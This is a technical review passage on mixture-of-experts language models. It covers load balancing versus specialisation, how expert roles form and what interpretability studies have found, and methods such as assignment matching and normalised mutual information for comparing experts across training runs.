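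Suppose a layer has four experts, sends each token to one of them, and has fᵢ = Pᵢ for all four. If the four experts receive equal shares of the tokens, the value is 4 × 4 × (1/4)² = 1. If one expert receives 70% of the tokens and the others receive 10% each, the value is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. If one expert receives every token, the value is 4.

Competition between experts, combined with pressure to use them evenly, can be enough to produce meaningful roles. Rossigneux and Haroun divided a layer of an image classifier into four blocks of neurons and used only the most responsive block for each image. During training, they rewarded a confident choice of block for each image and even use of the blocks across images, but did not assign classes to blocks. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, still shared a block about three times as often as chance would predict.

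However, using all experts equally does not always suit the data. Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to data with six equally common clusters. Without a balancing penalty, all 20 runs succeeded, and the router effectively used 6.09 experts. A mild penalty spread the work over about seven experts and did no harm. Stronger penalties cut the success rate to between 25% and 45%. These results come from one experiment with a fixed training budget, and the theorem does not cover balancing.

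A penalty like this may also make roles less repeatable. Six clusters don't divide evenly among 16 experts, so a router that must use all the experts equally has to split some clusters. If those clusters have no natural boundaries inside them, different seeds could well split them in different places. Candocia and colleagues didn't compare experts across runs, so this is a conjecture.

### The trade-off in language models

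In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between balance and specialisation on real text. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. The standard model had one MoE layer with 32 experts and used four per token, so each language could in principle have four experts to itself.

They used two scores, routing purity and expert utilisation. Routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It excludes tokens that appear in every language, such as digits and punctuation. Expert utilisation is highest when all the experts receive equal numbers of tokens. Both are summary figures, so similar values in two runs would support only claim (c).

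Across 98 configurations, weaker balancing increased purity and reduced utilisation. The trade-off was strongest when tokens had to be balanced within a single training sequence. Each sequence was in one language, so this rule pushed Korean tokens, for example, towards all 32 experts. When balance was measured over many sequences together, Korean tokens could go to a few experts while German tokens went to others, and the models had both high purity and high utilisation. The number of sequences mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods. Larger models with 9.6 billion parameters also predicted text better when balancing covered more sequences, even though their utilisation was the same.

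Falke and colleagues also built a router by hand that reserved four experts for each language. It applied this rule only to the half of the tokens most typical of their language, and the model learned how to route the rest. This version predicted text better than every fully learned router they tested. Ordinary training didn't find the best division available, even with data designed to have clear groups, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the convergence theorems to language models.

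### When do the roles settle?

If roles form early, the initial weights and the first batches of data strongly influence them. The best-known evidence for this, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *OpenMoE*, in which Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained some of the first openly released MoE language models. They found that routing depended mostly on the identity of the token and little on context. For example, the tokens most often routed to one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those most often routed to another included "have", "has" and "had".

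Xue and colleagues then compared checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training. The routing of the tokens "ed" and "an" hardly changed, even after the team had sharply reduced the share of code in the training data and switched to a different prediction task. They suggest that a token's usual expert has learned to process it, so sending it to an unfamiliar one would raise the loss. The same feedback loop would then keep an established division in place.

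Xue and colleagues inferred that the router learns which tokens to send to which expert around the warm-up stage at the start of training. But their released checkpoints were 200 billion tokens apart, too far to date the change so precisely. They also found routing by token identity in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, and suspected that Mixtral's developers had made its experts from copies of an existing dense model. Such experts would process context similarly at first, leaving fewer differences for training to enlarge.

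Newer measurements agree that much of the structure appears early. In the testbed of Falke and colleagues, purity and utilisation levelled off after about 25% to 30% of training, or roughly 3 billion tokens, though individual tokens could still have been changing experts after that without altering the averages. Hu and colleagues found that, early in the training of a 400-million-parameter model, a token's expert in one layer already helped predict its expert in the next. These links grew stronger as training went on, so the division was less settled early on than in OpenMoE, where routing was nearly fixed.

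## What roles have been found inside single trained models?

Whether a role appears again with a new seed depends on what counts as a role, and researchers who study trained models disagree about that. Some have described experts as specialists in narrow tasks, while others have described single experts that each handle several unrelated topics. A third description is of a few generalists, with the other experts used only occasionally. Some researchers doubt that people can interpret the routing at all.

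Nearly all of this evidence comes from published models, each from a single training run. None of the researchers compared expert roles between seeds, so their results don't directly test claims (a), (b) or (c), but they suggest what such a comparison should look for.

### Topic or syntax?

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, a language model with eight experts per MoE layer, tested whether its experts specialize by subject. They used text from the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal documents and code, and found no obvious pattern by topic. According to Lasy and colleagues, the developers concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than subject. The early OpenMoE models seemed to route mostly by token identity.

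Lasy's team repeated the Mixtral analysis on OpenAI's newer gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per token. Using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, they divided each source's share in an expert's routing profile by that source's base rate. A few experts received far more GitHub or arXiv text than the base rate, but most ratios were close to 1. If each source had dedicated experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

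This is good evidence that experts don't divide text by source. They may still divide it more finely, because a narrow role might not show up in classes this broad.

### Fine-grained tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They began with neurons, the entries in the list of numbers that each expert computes internally. Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only k neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the classifier needs 32, the concept is spread across many neurons.

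They applied the method to 12 existing models, some dense and some MoE, and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. A single neuron in the best MoE expert often did nearly as well as many neurons combined, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

The comparison gives MoE models an advantage because it searches more networks in them. For each concept, the researchers reported the best result from any layer and, in MoE models, any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so the search covered 1,024 networks, while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer. A larger search is more likely to find a good neuron by chance, which may explain part of the gap.

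Herbst's team then described whole experts. For each one, they found passages where its output, multiplied by its routing weight, was largest. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the tokens the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model used the description to judge 20 more passages, 10 of which came from text where the expert was active.

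They scored these judgements with F1, which combines the share of positive judgements that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of a possible 1 across eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One OLMoE expert handled chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and another handled the rules of role-playing games. An ERNIE expert completed phrases after conjunctions such as "and".

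The team also tested whether the descriptions predicted an expert's effect on the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, they generated sentences from the description alone, each with a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" should activate the expert, which should then make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the predicted word.

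The router left the expert unselected 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. That figure means little by itself, because OLMoE would leave a random expert unselected 87.5% of the time. The evidence is how often the expert ran and contributed on sentences written for it.

Another argument that experts perform narrow tasks is weaker. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the layer's average. Judged by the tokens they promoted, experts in late layers looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting clusters into smaller ones cannot lower this measure and usually raises it. For example, an expert that promoted only half the words in every broad cluster would look completely general with broad clusters and specialised with fine ones. The finer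 clustering itself therefore causes some of the increase, although the size of the increase may still be informative.

### Bundles of unrelated features

Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They could be related, such as anatomy and diseases, or have nothing in common. Lasy and colleagues call the second possibility the superposed specialisation hypothesis, and give two reasons to expect it:

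- Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Related topics often appear together, so they are more likely to get in each other's way.
- Load balancing over small amounts of text can spread one subject across many experts, as it did with single languages in the testbed of Falke and colleagues.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can describe, such as a type of code statement. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens routed to it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

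If an expert covered a single topic, its 20 features would all be in one cluster. If the features were chosen at random, they would occupy about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, so they were more coherent than chance but closer to a random mixture than to a single topic. One expert, for example, responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

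The count somewhat overstates how diverse the experts are. With 50 clusters, an expert devoted to programming could have features in several neighbouring clusters and so be counted as diverse. Examples such as code and spices are better evidence that one expert can cover unrelated topics.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what experts contribute instead of when the router selects them, and found both coherent and mixed experts. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and runs eight per token. Since each layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert added to each SAE feature.

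Contributions were more concentrated than routing weights. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied an average of 51% of a feature's positive input, while the largest routing weight averaged 23%. The researchers called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the contributions, averaged over a large body of text. By this definition, 62% of the features in layer 30 had exactly one dominant expert.

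They then had a language model describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominated. The percentages below are the share of those features that matched the expert's main theme, compared with a random sample from the other experts.

| Theme | Features of this expert | Features of other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
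| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Each of these experts covers a recognisable part of a broader field. But expert 72 in the same layer combined algorithms with exercise and health, much like the mixtures in Lasy's examples. Zhuo and colleagues report percentages only for the four experts in the table, so it isn't clear whether most experts are more focused, like the Java expert, or more mixed, like expert 72.

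### Looking inside experts, and making them smaller

Even if an expert serves several domains, its individual neurons may be specialised. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this in six released models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the expert's routing weight, on text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each type of text.

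Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different types and about 6% for random selections. The neurons for any one domain were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13% to 23% of experts, depending on the model, held a disproportionate share of a domain's exclusive neurons, together holding 66% to 83% of them.

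A model can therefore have neurons for code without having an expert that handles only code. This helps explain why earlier researchers saw some experts favour certain domains but found no clean division of domains between experts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, took the opposite approach and made the experts tiny. Each "rank-1" expert responds to one direction in the token's vector and can add to the model's activity along only one direction. Their models, trained on Wikipedia articles, had 8 layers with 1,024 experts each and between 76 and 84 million parameters in total, far fewer than a modern language model.

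Because each expert has a single output direction, the researchers could translate it into the words it makes more likely. They inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and sorted the experts by hand:

- About 15% were clear specialists. One promoted "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another the names of European capitals.
- About 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, such as verb stems into suffixes.
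- About 12% mostly collected very common tokens and odd fragments of text.
- The remaining 65% were moderately mixed.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call rank-1 experts "monosemantic by construction", or limited to one meaning by design, but their own count doesn't fully support this. An expert with a single output direction can still promote a mix of words, so shrinking experts doesn't guarantee roles that people can easily name.

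The two researchers also intervened on some of the experts with clear labels. Steering the router towards an expert for time words increased the probability of those words on 98% of 44 prompts, by a median of 321% across all 44. Rewriting a geographic expert's output reduced the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts but did not change it on control prompts.

The results of blocking an expert were more uneven:

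| Blocked expert | Change in probability of its words |
|---|---|
| Time words | −33.7% |
| Geographic words | −23.2% |
| Linking words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Number words | 0.0% |

The last two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. A label based on an expert's output can be accurate but make the expert seem more important than it is in ordinary use.

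The researchers identified these roles in single saved models. A companion study trained several versions with three seeds each, but it compared how well they predicted text and did not compare which experts they contained.

### A few generalists

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that matter across all subjects. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, into nine domains and averaged the routing weights for each. They defined a layer's "standing committee" in two steps:

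1. Keep the experts that rank among the top k in more than 80% of the domains.
2. From these, select every expert that no other expert beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

The analysis covered OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the nine layers described in most detail, the committees had two to five experts and received 30% to 70.5% of the routing weight. For example, three of the 128 experts in layer 46 of Qwen3 received 51%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had committees, even though its two shared experts already process every token.

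Experts in the committee often processed words such as "the", "in" and "which", while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a small core of experts handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, and that the rest supply specialist knowledge.

Blocking the core in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers highlighted in the paper, and the model failed to answer more than a third of the questions. However, the experiment didn't include blocking an equal number of other busy experts for comparison. Removing any experts that receive so much weight might do similar damage.

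The exam format may also explain much of the overlap between domains. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject. Zhou and colleagues found that format strongly influences which neurons are important. Samples in the same format shared 61% to 67% of their top neurons on average, but multiple-choice and free-form text on similar content shared only 35%. A committee found at the end of exam questions might therefore be much less dominant in other text, such as the middle of a novel.

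Committee membership was also sensitive to k, although the committees stayed small at every value tested. In OLMoE, which normally uses k = 8, 39% of the usual members remained at k = 6, 17% at k = 4, and fewer than 30% at k = 12 and k = 16.

### Can people make sense of the routing?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's formula, which gives nearly identical scores to tokens with nearly identical vectors. Tokens whose vectors are far apart can also get the same scores. For example, if every router row has a 0 in its second entry, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, 9) get the same scores.

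The researchers confirmed this pattern in five pretrained models. They conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its token vectors, and that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding that arrangement. Three of their experiments show how far routing can depart from what a person would expect:

- They took solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 different models, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems.
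- They gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. In the later layers, the two texts activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question.
- They gave another model pairs of related prompts. Each pair used nearly identical experts at first, but during the answers some pairs diverged sharply and others didn't. The prompts alone gave no indication of which would diverge.

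The four "seeds" in the maths experiment are repeated solutions from the same model, not new training runs. The overlap figure therefore doesn't show whether retraining would change the experts.

The experiments show that a text's overall subject predicts its routing poorly, but they don't rule out smaller patterns that people can understand. Lasy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict routing from SAE features and reached an F1 of 0.73 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on the token alone. Features for writing style or layout could also explain why two solutions to the same problem use different experts. In layer 30 of Qwen3, Zhuo and colleagues assigned 36 of the 128 experts to groups for text form, language, or names and identifiers.

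### Which accounts really conflict?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether an expert performs one narrow task or handles several unrelated things, because Lasy's team and Herbst and colleagues both studied OLMoE. Lasy's team compared the two kinds of description by writing one set with their own method, RouterInterp, and another with Herbst and colleagues' approach, then giving both sets to the same scorer. RouterInterp's descriptions scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, while the other set scored 0.31 and 0.38. In OLMoE, 19% of the task descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

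Herbst's team had reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but its test was easier. Half of its passages were positive, so always answering "active" would get an F1 of 0.67. In Lasy's test only 15% were positive, so the same strategy would get 0.26. Herbst's positive passages were also the ones that activated each expert most strongly, while Lasy's included any passage in which the router selected the expert.

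Both sets of results make sense if an expert has its largest effect on one task but also receives many other tokens. The task description then fits that effect, while the bundle description covers more of the tokens the expert receives. The bundle description is better supported as a complete account of what experts do, although even RouterInterp's scores leave much of the routing unexplained.

The standing committee, in which three experts receive half the routing weight, is harder to reconcile with a broad division of labour. Zhuo and colleagues also studied layer 46 of Qwen3 and found that every expert dominated some features. The ten experts with the most features accounted for 30% of all links between experts and features, compared with 8% if the links had been spread equally. The links were spread unevenly, but much less so than the routing weight.

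Zhuo's team counted features over a large body of text, giving rare and common features equal weight, whereas Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged routing weights on exam questions. A few experts could process very common words while thousands of rarer features are divided among the rest. The evidence for a committee on exam questions is reasonably strong, but it doesn't show that a few generalists do most of the processing on all text.

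The other accounts are easier to reconcile. A mixed expert can contain specialised neurons. The arrangement of token vectors could also determine the routing even if people can name the features in each expert's share, because those features are part of the arrangement.

### How the level of description affects apparent stability

Roles can look stable or unstable across two runs depending on how finely a researcher describes them. Suppose a layer has two experts and the text has four equally common topics. The table shows an invented split of the topics between the experts in each run.

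| Expert index | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Java, geometry | Java, algebra |
| 2 | web code, algebra | web code, geometry |

The two runs are identical when their experts are compared by broad subject, since every expert handles half code and half mathematics. They also agree when compared by single topic, because each has exactly one expert that handles Java. But no expert in the second run has the same pair of topics as an expert in the first. Someone looking for "the Java expert" would find it in both runs and might not notice that removing it would damage geometry in one and algebra in the other.

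Bundles of unrelated topics are likely to be especially hard to reproduce. If a layer assigned 20 topics to ten experts in random pairs, each pair would have a 1 in 19 chance of recurring in a second run, so an average of about 0.5 of the ten pairs would recur. Real experts don't combine topics completely at random, but if the main requirement is that the topics rarely appear together, many combinations may work about equally well. Lasy and colleagues leave open why experts end up with their particular combinations.

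Broad labels have the opposite problem, in that they can hide differences between runs. Zhuo and colleagues labelled 28 of the 128 experts in layer 30 of Qwen3 as computing experts. If a second run also had 28 computing experts, a researcher could match them to the first 28 in any order and report perfect agreement, even if their specialities within computing were completely different. With labels this broad, claim (b), that the same roles return under new indices, requires only that each label has the same number of experts in both runs, which makes it no stronger than a form of claim (c).

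A standing committee could also make a layer look stable if the score weights experts by how much routing they receive. Suppose a second run of Qwen3 reproduced the three committee members in layer 46 and gave the other 125 experts new roles. The share of roles that returned would be 2% if all experts counted equally, but 51% if they were weighted by their share of the routing on the exam questions.

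Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons and whole experts by importance at successive checkpoints within a single run. They compared the rankings using a correlation where 1 means the order is unchanged. Each expert keeps its index throughout training, so the experts did not need to be renumbered. The rankings were more stable for experts than for neurons. In OLMoE, the median correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. In OpenMoE, it was 0.92 for experts and 0.84 for neurons.

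The small changes in neurons also added up. Between the first and last pretraining checkpoints, the correlation for neurons was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. An expert's total importance can stay the same while different neurons inside it become important, so comparing whole experts can miss substantial changes in how they work.

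## How can the roles of two training runs be compared?

Experts are numbered arbitrarily in each run, so a researcher has to work out which expert in one run corresponds to which in the other. The usual method, called matching, is to calculate how similar each expert in one run is to each expert in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

### A worked example

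Suppose two runs, A and B, each have a layer with three experts, and a researcher sorts the tokens into digits, punctuation and names. The experts have these routing profiles:

| Expert | Digits | Punctuation | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

One simple measure of similarity is overlap, which takes the smaller of the two shares for each class and adds them up. For A1 and B2 it is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Overlap ranges from 0, for profiles with no class in common, to 1, for identical profiles.

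| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Pairing experts that have the same index gives an average overlap of (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.37. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1 gives the highest average, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.87.

With three experts there are only six pairings to check, but with 64 experts the number of pairings has 90 digits. Finding the best one is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in a time that grows only with the cube of the number of experts. Each pair of experts gets a mismatch score, which could be 1 minus their overlap. The algorithm subtracts the lowest score in each row from the whole row. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row, so this lowers all the totals equally and doesn't change which pairing is best. In the example, the scores of A1–B2,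 A2–B3 and A3–B1 all become 0, and no pairing can have a lower total. In harder cases, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until a complete pairing of zeros appears.

Matching the most similar pair of experts first can lower the total overlap. Suppose digits make up 60% and 10% of the traffic of two experts in run A, and 40% and 90% in run B, and the rest is punctuation. The 60% and 40% experts are the most similar pair, with an overlap of 0.8, but matching them leaves the 10% and 90% experts, which have an overlap of only 0.2. The other pairing has two overlaps of 0.7, for a total of 1.4 instead of 1.0.

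### Comparing weights

Comparing the experts' weights requires no text and no choice of token classes. Tran and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

One is to measure the distance between router rows. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't affect the layer's output, so Tran's team first centres the rows by subtracting their average. With hats marking centred values, the cost of pairing expert i with expert j is:

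Cᵢⱼ = √(‖Ŵᵢ − Ŵ′ⱼ‖² + (b̂ᵢ − b̂′ⱼ)²)

In the earlier two-expert layer, the scores were 2x and −x, and after the swap and shift they were 4 and 3x + 4. Centring turns the original weights into 1.5 and −1.5, the new weights into −1.5 and 1.5, and every bias into 0. Original expert 1 is then at distance 0 from new expert 2 and distance 3 from new expert 1, so matching recovers the swap.

The other method compares the weights inside the experts. An expert's hidden neurons have no fixed order either. As *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) points out, subtracting one expert's weights from another's can therefore show a large difference between experts that differ only in the order of their neurons. Tran and colleagues instead compare Gram matrices, which add up products of weights over all the neurons:

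Cᵢⱼ = √(‖AᵢᵀAᵢ − A′ⱼᵀA′ⱼ‖² + ‖BᵢBᵢᵀ − B′ⱼB′ⱼᵀ‖²)

Here Aᵢ holds the input weights and biases of expert i's neurons, and Bᵢ holds the output weights and biases. If the input is a single number and there are no biases, AᵢᵀAᵢ is the sum of the squared input weights. Two neurons with weights 1 and 3 give 10 in either order. But weights of 1 and −3 also give 10, although a ReLU neuron with a weight of −3 responds only to negative inputs. Experts that do different things can therefore have the same AᵢᵀAᵢ.

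In tests on vision models with four densely gated experts, both methods found good pairings. Tran and colleagues ranked all 24 possible pairings of the experts from lowest to highest loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, and the selected pairings had average ranks between 2.1 and 4.6.

These conditions were favourable, however, because Tran's team put a new MoE layer into an already trained network and trained only that layer, so the experts in both runs received the same input vectors. Comparing weights requires two runs to represent inputs in the same coordinates, which models trained separately from scratch generally don't. If run A stores in the first entry of a vector what run B stores in the second, the router row (1, 0) in A does the same job as (0, 1) in B, but the two rows look unrelated.

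### Comparing tokens, outputs and effects

If both models split text into the same tokens, researchers can compare experts by the tokens they receive, which avoids the problem of coordinates. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026, *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*) counted the tokens shared by each possible pair of experts, then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the experts so that the total was as large as possible. They aligned neighbouring layers of one model, but the same method works for one layer in two runs. In a standard model with 16 experts per layer, a token's top experts in neighbouring layers corresponded 62% of the time after alignment, compared with about 6% for independent, evenly spread routing.

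Counting the tokens that two experts share can reveal differences that comparing their profiles would miss. If one expert handles years and another handles prices, both may have the profile of a digit expert without sharing any tokens. But experts that receive many tokens also share many by chance. Two experts that each receive a random half of the text have a quarter of it in common, so the count needs to be corrected for the overlap expected by chance.

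Profiles and shared tokens describe only an expert's inputs. To compare outputs, a researcher can record the size of each expert's contribution on every token and correlate the two lists. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) does this for single neurons, using their responses to a common set of stimuli. The correlation doesn't depend on internal coordinates, but the size of a contribution doesn't reveal its content. A list of the words that each expert makes more likely, like those Herbst's team used, shows some of that content but leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

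Ablation, or removing a component to see what changes, captures those later effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used it to compare SAE features, not experts, but the method carries over. Li trained SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of a vision model and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′, on images kept out of training:

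ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. If removing the match has the same effect at half the strength, ε is exactly 0.25, so the pair just passes.

In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely aligned weights failed, so similar weights don't guarantee similar effects, even when both SAEs work on the same model.

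Researchers could compare experts from separately trained MoE models by removing each expert in turn and measuring how the next-token probabilities change, since both models use the same vocabulary. This takes a lot of compute because each expert needs its own pass through the test text, which means 1,024 passes for OLMoE. Other experts may also compensate for the removed one, so a small change doesn't prove that it did little.

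### A measure that needs no matching

Two runs can also be treated as two ways of sorting the same tokens into groups. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well a token's group in one run predicts its group in the other. Let p(a, b) be the fraction of tokens whose top expert is a in run A and b in run B, and let p(a) and p(b) be the fractions for each run separately. Then:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

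NMI = 2I / (H(A) + H(B))

The entropy of run A's groups, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), measures how hard it is to guess a token's expert in advance. H(B) is the same quantity for run B. NMI is 1 if each run's groups determine the other's, and 0 if the two groupings are unrelated.

For example, suppose two runs with two experts each divide 100 tokens like this:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 40 |
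| A2 | 40 | 10 |

Each run splits the tokens evenly, so both entropies are 1. The two cells of 40 contribute 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.54 to I, and the two cells of 10 contribute 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.26. NMI is therefore 0.28.

Renumbering B's experts swaps the columns of the table, which only reorders the four terms of the sum. NMI therefore doesn't change, and the experts don't need to be matched first. The share of tokens on which the runs agree, however, rises from 20% when experts are paired by index to 80% after matching. Two unrelated even splits would already agree on about half the tokens, which helps explain why NMI is only 0.28 when agreement is 80%.

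NMI is also above zero for unrelated groupings when the number of tokens is limited. With 64 equally busy experts in each run and 10,000 tokens, unrelated routing would have an NMI of about 0.05. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) gives an extreme case in which one grouping puts every object in a group of its own. The standard formula for mutual information then gives the highest possible value, although that grouping contains no information.

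A common correction subtracts the average score of random groupings with the same group sizes. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction by shuffling the expert assignments within each layer. It compares experts with clusters of tokens with similar meanings, and NMI exceeds the shuffled level by 0.14 for the paper's own router and by less than 0.001 for one of the competing routers.

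Huang and colleagues' scores measure how orderly the routing is within each run. The same score from another seed would support only claim (c). *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* also scores each run separately, by how distinct its experts' token distributions are. The average score was 0.808 for one type of router and varied by only 0.001 across three seeds, which again supports only claim (c). To test whether the same roles recur, one has to compute NMI between one run's experts and the other's.

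### Why a good match can be misleading

The best of many pairings tends to have high overlap even when two runs are unrelated. In the worked example, suppose we randomly shuffle the three shares within each of run B's profiles. Each expert stays as specialised as before, but the class it favours is now random. A fixed pairing then has an average overlap of 0.53, while the best pairing averages 0.74. In 22% of shuffles, the three experts favour different classes and the best pairing reaches 0.87, the same as the original result, so that result is weak evidence that both runs developed the same roles.

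The evidence is weaker still if the three experts process equally many tokens and the three classes are equally common. Two experts couldn't each have 70% digits among their tokens, because there wouldn't be enough digits. So any two runs with three strong specialists must match at this level of description. Two runs could differ in more ways if they were compared by finer classes or individual tokens.

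A fair baseline must repeat every step that could have raised the real score. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matches features between separately trained models. For its baseline, it shifts one model's recordings in time relative to the other's and solves the matching again after every shift. Shifting the whole recording as a block preserves the similarity between neighbouring moments, and the same precaution makes sense for neighbouring tokens. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the best of 500 alignment attempts, so it estimates chance by taking the best of 500 random alignments and repeating this 1,000 times.

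Sampling noise can also make a match look better than it is. As an extreme case, suppose each run has 64 experts, and the similarity between any two experts from different runs is a random number from 0 to 1. A pairing chosen in advance would average 0.5. The best pairing would average about 0.97 on the text used to choose it, but only 0.5 on new text. Pairing and scoring should therefore use different tokens, preferably from different documents. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (Yu, Wang and Chen, 2026) sets a similar rule for comparing two versions of a computation. The alignment must be learned on separate data, and individual test examples can't be rematched.

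Tang and colleagues reported no shuffled baseline for their vision model, so some of the resemblance they saw between seeds could come from the alignment itself.

Even a genuine match in traffic doesn't prove that the experts do the same thing. Yu and colleagues give the example of one expert that doubles a number and another that adds 1. Doubling first turns z into 2z + 1, while adding first gives 2z + 2. Both orders use each expert once, so the usage figures are identical. Conversely, if two experts give the same output for a token, the router can shift weight between them without changing the result.

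### Roles that split or merge

One-to-one matching assumes that each role stays in one piece. Suppose half of all tokens are digits, a quarter are punctuation and a quarter are names. Run A has one expert for each class. Run B has two digit experts and a third that handles everything else:

| Expert | Role | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | digits | 50% |
| A2 | punctuation | 25% |
| A3 | names | 25% |
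| B1 | digits | 25% |
| B2 | digits | 25% |
| B3 | punctuation and names | 50% |

The best matching is A1 with B1 (overlap 1), A2 with B3 (0.5) and A3 with B2 (0), which gives an average overlap of 0.5. The name expert seems to have vanished, even though B3 handles all the names.

Matching each expert to its most similar counterpart in the other run can hide differences, because several experts can share the same counterpart. Suppose run A has three digit experts and run B has one each for digits, punctuation and names. All of A's experts would match B's digit expert and score 1. Matching from B to A would give an average of only 1/3, because A has no punctuation or name expert. Khosla and Williams show that this kind of score can also make a large network look similar to almost everything.

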